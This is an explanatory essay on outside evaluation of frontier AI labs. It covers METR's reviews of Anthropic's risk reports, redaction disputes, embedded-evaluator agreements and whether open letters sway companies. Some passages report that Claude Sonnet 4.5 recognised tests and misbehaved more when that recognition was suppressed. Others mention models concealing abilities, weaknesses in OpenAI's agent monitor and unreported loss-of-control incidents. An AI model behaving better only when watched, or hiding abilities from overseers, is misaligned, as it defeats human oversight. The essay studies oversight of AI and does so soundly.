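An outsider can use a chatbot as any customer does, send it messages automatically through a programming interface (API), study the model's internal calculations, or read the company's records and question its staff. With the chatbot for teenagers, each kind of access would expose different errors.

| Access | Errors it can expose | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
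| Public product | Harmful replies that ordinary users meet; an advertised safeguard that doesn't work | Rare failures; whether the model or a filter blocked a bad reply |
| API | A failure rate higher than the company claims; faults that appear only in long conversations or other languages | Good behaviour that the model saves for tests; problems with models that only staff use |
| Model internals | Abilities that the model conceals; signs that it recognises a test | Test results that the company left out; careless use of the model by staff |
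| Records and staff | Omitted results, miscounted data, ignored warnings, unreleased models | Anything that nobody wrote down, or that the company withholds or falsifies |

Researchers with access to a model's internals can observe which patterns become active as it answers, and can alter them. In 2025 Anthropic's staff found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to treating a conversation as a possible test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. An outsider who saw only the replies would have judged the model too favorably and couldn't have discovered why.

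*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an example in which METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. No customer could have found them. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

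An evaluator can have one kind of access without the others. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it could test the model through an API for ten working days and read the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. For its November assessment, METR saw far more of Anthropic's records but didn't try the unreleased models they described. An evaluator who only reads documents about a model could miss a fault that a short conversation with it would reveal.

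The access that exposes the most serious errors, such as an interview with an Anthropic engineer, tends to produce evidence that the fewest people can check, because almost nobody else can repeat the interview. Tests of the public product are easier to check because anyone with an account can repeat them.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. One section considered the danger that AI could automate research, including AI research. If a model could do the work of AI researchers, AI's abilities might grow faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low.

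According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests were no longer informative. The crucial survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

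Eleven people chose that answer, and five gave others. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR objected that the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and that one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

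### Why "under 50%" doesn't mean "very low"

Let *a* be the probability that the model can automate research, *c*₁ the probability of a catastrophe if it can, and *c*₂ the probability if it can't. The total risk is then

*R* = *a* × *c*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *c*₂

Anthropic's argument needed the probability *a* to be very small, but the survey could show only that staff put it below 50%. All 16 could have ticked "unlikely" even if they thought the chance was 45%, which is not very low.

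A larger survey with the same answers would not narrow the estimate, because colleagues' guesses about the same model are not separate trials. If 1,600 people ticked the same box, their answers would still be consistent with any probability from zero to just under 50%. When a company tests a chatbot, by contrast, each clean conversation is a separate trial, so more of them lower the upper bound on the failure rate.

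The total risk could still be tiny if *c*₁ were tiny. With *a* at 45% and *c*₁ at 1 in 10,000, the first term of the sum is about 1 in 22,000. But Anthropic would then have needed evidence about what happens after a model automates research, and its case relied on the model being unable to automate research.

METR also criticised the argument for neglecting partial automation. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose what to study, it could still speed up AI progress enormously and create some of the same dangers as full automation. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

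The wording of the survey could have encouraged reassuring answers too. Its introduction described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" a level of capability that would require stricter precautions, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If two people had misread the question in a way that made the model look more capable, and two others had misread it the opposite way, the follow-up would have corrected the first two answers and left the other two in the total.

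METR considered the framing and the follow-ups minor problems. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It was more worried about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards the tools had made them about 20% faster.

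Most of the changes METR suggested would take little effort. Anthropic could survey more people, use neutral wording, and either add an answer such as "under 1%" or let people type any percentage. METR also wanted the company to report measurements that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly its training methods were becoming more efficient.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence outside the report. Its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

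Anthropic's survey could have produced the same result for a much more dangerous model, so the method isn't safe to use again just because Anthropic turned out to be right about this one. And if only the company's staff can use a model, there will be no months of public use to reassure anyone about it.

The review also took more than seven weeks. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. That same month, Anthropic announced the more capable Mythos, which the review did not cover.

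Confidential access mattered here. The public could already read in the model's system card that five people had first given other answers, but METR learned about the missing answer only from private correspondence with Anthropic. It also learned that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. The report left out that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

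Anthropic supplied the facts that exposed its own mistake, which is good evidence that it was cooperating. It is weaker evidence of whether METR would have caught a company that wanted to hide the missing answer. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR had already acknowledged that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

### The August 2026 report

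By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In that month's public risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

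The public statement accurately summarized the company's central estimate. But "less than 2" would also describe an estimate of 1.2, so readers could not tell that the company's estimate was close to 2 or that the company was unsure whether the true factor was below 2. The February survey had a similar weakness, because it recorded that each probability was below 50% but not how far below. Both would have been more informative if they had given numerical estimates instead of thresholds.

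### METR's estimate

METR then made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. This range was a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels it a confidence interval. METR did calculate a confidence interval for one of these kinds of evidence, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines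 many benchmarks into a single score.

| METR's measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmarks are. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

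METR's factor of 2 doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was wrong. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Its estimate was also for October, by which time Anthropic had newer models.

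Staff impressions were again hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, staff would still have to wait for training runs. If staff work and waiting each take half the time needed to improve a model, making the staff 12 times faster makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster.

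METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the estimate, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

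This disagreement matters even though everyone involved thought the immediate risk was low. In February, Anthropic had written that if it became less sure that its model couldn't automate research, its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive. A company that decides for itself whether it has become less sure also decides how much evidence it has to provide.

### What Anthropic removed

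Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk, but METR reported that the company had redacted "a majority" of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, details of what might slow its research, and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

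Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic alone decided which details to remove, and its reason was partly about safety. If AI development is already dangerously fast, publishing a method for speeding it up would add to the danger. But this reason could justify hiding nearly all the evidence about acceleration, because the details that would best convince an outsider that a method works are also the ones a rival would most want.

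A company can sometimes publish a measure of progress without explaining how it achieved that progress. Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI released data showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. The release weakens any general claim that developers must keep such measures secret, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's figures would have been equally safe to publish.

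METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. More readers would have been especially helpful for this reason. A competent evaluator could have reported clear evidence with little loss, but another expert might have noticed something in this ambiguous evidence that both METR and Anthropic missed.

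The public also tends to get a simpler version of the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press story with the summary that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary omits the range from 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### From a veto to redaction rights

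METR's terms with Anthropic improved during 2026, though not steadily. For the review of the February report, a confidentiality agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information. Because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. It used neither power, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would probably have noticed if the review had never been published.

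METR wanted to stop accepting general vetoes and allow only redactions. By May, it was telling readers how much redactions affected the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But when METR summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's system card in September, Anthropic could still edit the summary.

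| Date | METR's work | Company's power over the text | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Review of the February risk report | Redactions and a veto | Anthropic had used neither |
| May 2026 | Study of AI agents at four companies | Redactions | Nothing redacted was important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| September 2026 | Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review and editing | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
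| October 2026 | Terms for METR's embedded evaluators | Redaction of certain sensitive findings, but no veto | METR will publish its results |
| November 2026 | Review of the August report and estimate of acceleration | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its estimate |

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) explains that six METR staff can use the company's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, on company hardware and in its offices. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman,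 said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

Removing the veto was an improvement, but a broad right to redact can come fairly close to a veto. A company could remove every fact behind an unfavourable conclusion and tell the public that the evaluator had offered only an opinion. METR's right to disclose redactions limits this tactic, since readers at least learn that METR had reasons it couldn't publish. But METR noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's own future access.

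A company can limit a review by withholding information or reducing its scope, as well as by controlling the text. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and partway through the November assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Preserving the check would have required a promise from the company not to reduce the scope once the work had begun. A ban on vetoes or a narrower redaction right would not have prevented the change.

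### Checking the reviewer

METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in both cases, so nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would let METR publish a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to keep using, or what it would redact from the explanation. Two reviews of an unusually cooperative company also can't show how often METR misses something. To measure that, somebody would have to plant errors in the records or, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits, give a second team the same evidence.

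If two teams each had a 30% chance of missing a flaw and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 9% of the time. Teams that share training and assumptions will often make the same mistake, so it would help if one team came from outside METR's circle.

Redactions could have expiry dates. A detail about training methods that is very valuable to a rival today may be common knowledge in 18 months, and outsiders could then check whether the evidence had supported METR's conclusion. Expiry dates wouldn't help with a decision that can't wait, but evaluators would know that other experts would eventually read their work.

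A government could examine the secret evidence sooner. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. Congress could review it unredacted without giving it to competitors, although most members would need independent experts to interpret it.

People who work on these evaluations disagree about how ready the field is to check companies' claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments designed to confirm or refute developers' specific safety claims. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this is premature. She argues that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and that scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. She thinks safety standards can't develop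 if people have to rely on opaque judgment.

The February review gives some support to both sides. METR could refute the specific claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold, in the way Apollo would like. But correcting the count didn't fix the argument, because 16 answers of "under 50%" would have been as inadequate as 15. METR could explain that problem in public, and anyone who knows some probability can check its reasoning, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind its November estimate.

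GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for what evaluators should do when they find something alarming. The value of those reports to outsiders will depend on how much evidence remains after the company redacts them.

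## Whether open letters change what companies do

Evaluators can complain about a company's redactions but can't overrule them. People outside the company have even less power, and many have tried to gain some by publishing open letters.

A company can easily ignore a private request. Once an open letter makes the request public, journalists can ask for an answer, and silence starts to look like a refusal. Signatures from experts who disagree about much else show that the demand is more than one person's preoccupation. Employees can bring up the letter in meetings, and customers and lawmakers can quote it.

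Open letters are harder to evade when they make specific demands. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Anyone can check whether the framework is public, but the White House could have answered a general request for "more transparency" with a press release.

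People who sign an open letter usually can't see the company's records, so they can't tell whether a reassuring reply is true. They also can't fine the company or stop a release. Unless somebody with more power takes up the demand, the company loses only some goodwill by refusing.

### Six letters compared

| Letter | Demand | Signatories | Company's reply | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
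| December 2021, to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Independent review of research on young people's mental health, shared data and an oversight trust | More than 250 academics at first, later more than 300 | Did not set up the trust | A small data-sharing pilot in 2024 |
| March 2024, to AI developers | A promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith | More than 350 researchers and others | No joint promise | A year later, no major developer fully protected outside testers |
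| June 2024, "A Right to Warn" | Freedom for staff to warn boards, regulators and, as a last resort, the public | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline | A Californian law has protected some safety staff since January 2026 |
| Early August 2025, to OpenAI | Answers to seven questions about its restructuring | More than 100 at first, including Nobel laureates and former staff | No point-by-point answer | OpenAI restructured in October, on terms agreed with two attorneys general |
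| Late August 2025, to Google DeepMind | Firm dates for safety reports, and details of who tests its models | 60 British parliamentarians | Google said it was keeping its commitments | Google published safety documents when it launched Gemini 3 Pro |
| September 2026, to all frontier AI companies | Conditions for embedded evaluators | More than 100 experts | OpenAI published its own principles four days later | Evaluators moved in, often on narrower terms |

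Something changed after five of these letters, but people tend to write letters about issues that are already in the news, when a company is also under pressure from other sources. If companies changed course after 40% of scandals without a letter and 50% of scandals with one, four in five of the changes that followed a letter would have happened anyway.

### The letter to Zuckerberg

After Meta's internal research on teenagers leaked, academics wrote to Zuckerberg asking for independent reviews of all the company's past, present and future work on young people's mental health, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *‘Meta must do better’* (2021). They also asked Meta to share data with large studies that follow young people around the world, and proposed an independent trust to assess the evidence. The University of Bath's *Academics join global call on Meta for more rigorous study*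 explains that the trust would have built on Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post.

In January 2024, Meta and the non-profit Center for Open Science announced a pilot that would give a few research teams data from Instagram users who agreed to take part. This met a small part of the second demand, but it came more than two years after the letter. More than 40 states had sued Meta over harm to children just three months before the announcement, and Zuckerberg was due to testify to the Senate about child safety the same week. The lawsuits and the hearing are more likely causes than the letter.

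### Protection for testers, and two letters from August 2025

The researchers who wanted legal protection for AI testing complained that companies' terms of service often banned the methods testers needed. They wanted companies to promise a voluntary version of the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues later proposed for auditors, with independent reviewers helping to decide who deserved protection from account bans. The promise would have required little of companies, yet Stanford HAI found a year later that no major developer had fully provided this protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office also rejected a related legal exemption, partly because the main obstacle was companies' control of their own platforms.

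The British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. The dates were documented, but Google could argue that it had complied because the commitment was weak. Companies had agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders helped to assess their models.

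The letter may have encouraged a change that was under way at Google. The company published safety documents promptly for Gemini 3 Pro that November, but it had already published one on launch day for another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, four weeks before the parliamentarians wrote. Europe's AI Act had also started to apply to such models by November.

OpenAI's restructuring shows more clearly who had power over the company. OpenAI had planned to remove its non-profit parent's control of the business. In April 2025 former employees and other critics addressed a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, rather than to OpenAI, asking them to intervene. The attorneys general could have blocked the plan in court. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and credited both "civic leaders" and its talks with the attorneys general.

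The Midas Project organised the August letter, which went to OpenAI itself. Its signatories asked, for example, whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit. The public got some answers in October, when the attorneys general published their terms. Organisers of such letters can also face legal demands. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, later said that OpenAI had subpoenaed the group for its communications about the restructuring, as part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk.

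### Letters and warnings from staff

A company depends on its employees, which gives them leverage that academics lack. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The employees had won a concession, but Google dropped the weapons rule in February 2025.

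OpenAI's staff succeeded faster in November 2023. After the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within days. The company could hardly have operated without them. But they were seeking to restore a chief executive, not to demand safer products, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that his departure had put in doubt.

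Only 13 people signed "A Right to Warn", six of them anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the AI risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

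OpenAI made its most important concession about two weeks before the letter appeared, when it released former staff from lifelong promises not to criticise the company. In May 2024 the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI threatened to cancel departing employees' shares if they did not sign such a promise, and Altman had apologised. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign and had expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. His refusal and the leaked documents probably did more than the letter to change the policy.

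California's SB 53 came closer to granting what the 13 had asked for. It bars companies from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The letter gave legislators a good example of why such protection was needed. But an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, included similar protections and was already before the legislature when the letter came out.

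Warnings from former staff need checking too. David Duvenaud, who once led a team that tested models at Anthropic, signed the evaluators' letter in 2026. In *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he said that OpenAI had not disclosed all its loss-of-control incidents. Duvenaud knows the field well, but his time at Anthropic gave him no direct access to OpenAI's records.

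### The evaluators' letter of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of evaluators behind the AEF-1 standard, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter setting out what such promises should mean. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage were among the signatories.

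They wanted evaluators to examine how companies train, deploy and oversee their models, as well as the models themselves and any serious incidents. They also set five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent. An AI company shouldn't own or govern the organisation that evaluates it, give it other significant business, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company should have several evaluators with different expertise, who can report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
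3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, and speak to the board without going through management. Companies may redact information only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies must not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
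5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. The exceptions are to protect data about customers and other third parties.

The third condition allows more secrecy than it appears to. Anthropic could claim that the details it removed from METR's November review were critical intellectual property. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a source who said that what the companies treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This makes the time limit a valuable part of the demand.

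### What the companies had granted by December

The four assessors that OpenAI took on in November are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their agreements differ, and Transluce's is the best documented. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project due to start in early December.

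| What the signatories asked for | What companies had granted |
|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Accenture has a large business partnership with Anthropic |
| Several evaluators | Four at OpenAI; METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
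| A route to the board | Transluce can take concerns to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings |
| Protection from retaliation | Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but both companies still choose their evaluators |
| Access equal to internal assessors' | Close to this for METR at Anthropic; selected models, records and staff at OpenAI |

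Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's board, which comes close to meeting the letter's demand, although its staff must normally go to OpenAI's managers first. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, because those models may be OpenAI's most capable.

Access at OpenAI is also much narrower than the signatories wanted. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access".

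Conversations with staff are also restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule may deter nervous engineers from making contact. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

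Even a frank interview may not produce anything the public can read. Under its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is much better than silence, but the public would know only that something was left out.

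OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A pilot is a reasonable way to start, particularly when outsiders will handle trade secrets. The criticism is fair mainly because Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised more, so critics are holding the company to its own pledge.

The evaluators also accepted less than their "minimum". Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance had all signed the letter in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later their organisation announced the more limited terms. They may well have been right to accept, because refusing would have left them with no access. But the Forum's members could put real pressure on the companies if they all refused to work on weaker terms. Under the White House accord, OpenAI and Anthropic each need an outside auditor or evaluator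 by the end of December, although a consulting firm could do the work instead.

### What moved the companies in 2026

The letter opens by welcoming the companies' own calls for embedded evaluators, so the signatories can't take credit for the idea. NPR links Altman's promise to the alarm that followed his company's break-in at Hugging Face, and to Anthropic's announcement of a similar plan. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) also says the pledges came during a week of online alarm about AI safety.

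OpenAI published its principles for assessors four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four areas of work, including whether training rewards deception and whether staff follow the conditions in their own safety arguments. These overlap with what the signatories wanted evaluators to examine, but four days is little time to write and approve such a document. The principles also gave companies time to fix problems before publication.

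Negotiations over the contracts were harder. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control" by the company. A month later, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators work.

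Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gave METR access and gave Anthropic no veto over METR's conclusions. The letter may have helped METR bargain, but METR had been trying to remove vetoes since the spring. Anthropic presented the arrangement as following its own September commitment and the White House accord. OpenAI also cited the accord, according to Mowshowitz. The president, who had signed the accord, has far more power over the companies than 100 experts do.

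The security incidents themselves led to at least one major change. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. Neither company had given up as much in response to a letter.

The evaluators' letter probably had its greatest effect on how people judge the agreements. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard the signatories had recommended as an example. But METR and others had adopted AEF-1 before September, so even this practice was already spreading.

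### When publicity works

Researchers have measured the effect of bad publicity more directly in workplace safety. In 2009 OSHA, the agency that Michaels later ran, began issuing press releases about workplaces it had fined more than about $40,000. The economist Matthew Johnson compared what happened around workplaces just above and just below that cut-off, which should otherwise have been similar. In a 2020 paper he calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance among other employers as much as one press release did. Those employers apparently feared trouble with their workers if they were publicized too.

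This is strong evidence that public shaming can change what companies do. But OSHA's inspectors had entered the workplaces, found violations and imposed fines before any press release went out. Most people who sign open letters have no such findings to publicise. An evaluator embedded in a company might, so a letter that persuades a company to admit one could do more good later than when it is published.

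A company's situation also affects how it responds. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies gave in more often when the boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their sales or reputation had already declined. OpenAI was in a similar position in September 2026, which may explain why Altman made a large promise before the evaluators had published any demands.

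Critics of embedded evaluation, such as Bak-Coleman, see a closer parallel in the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American nuclear reactors. Federal rules require plant owners to give these inspectors an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. The evaluators asked for almost the same arrangement, but a plant owner can't send an inspector away for writing a harsh report.

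### Signatures and evidence

A sceptic might question the use of famous signatories to demand scientific evidence from companies, since signing a letter takes a minute and usually requires no sacrifice. A March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer announced such a pause. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had set up his own AI company, xAI, that month.

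Signatures can also make a group look more diverse than it is. Rajiv Dattani signed the evaluators' letter as co-founder of the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that helps fund AVERI. Bak-Coleman points out that Dattani also sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Several signatories work for organisations that have since gained access to AI companies. These interests don't make the demands wrong, but they mean that such signatures aren't separate, disinterested opinions.

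Hinton's signature is good evidence that a leading scientist takes the risks seriously, but it doesn't help much in deciding how long a redaction should last, which depends on law and commerce as much as on computer science. The same is true of many of the other signatures.

However, most of these letters make requests, which need good reasons more than proof. The researchers who asked for legal protection also published a paper comparing companies' policies, so readers could check the complaint. *An Open Letter to Mr. Mark Zuckerberg*, written by academics, is careful not to exaggerate and states that nothing in the leaks suggested that social media causes suicide, self-harm or mental illness. The academics based their demand on Meta's "ethical and moral obligation" to meet established standards of evidence, so they didn't need to show that Instagram was harmful.

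A useful check on a letter is whether it would still be persuasive with only one signature. The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro would be, because the release dates are the same whoever points them out. The call for a pause depended much more on its signatories, because its main factual claim was a prediction about future AI that nobody could yet test.
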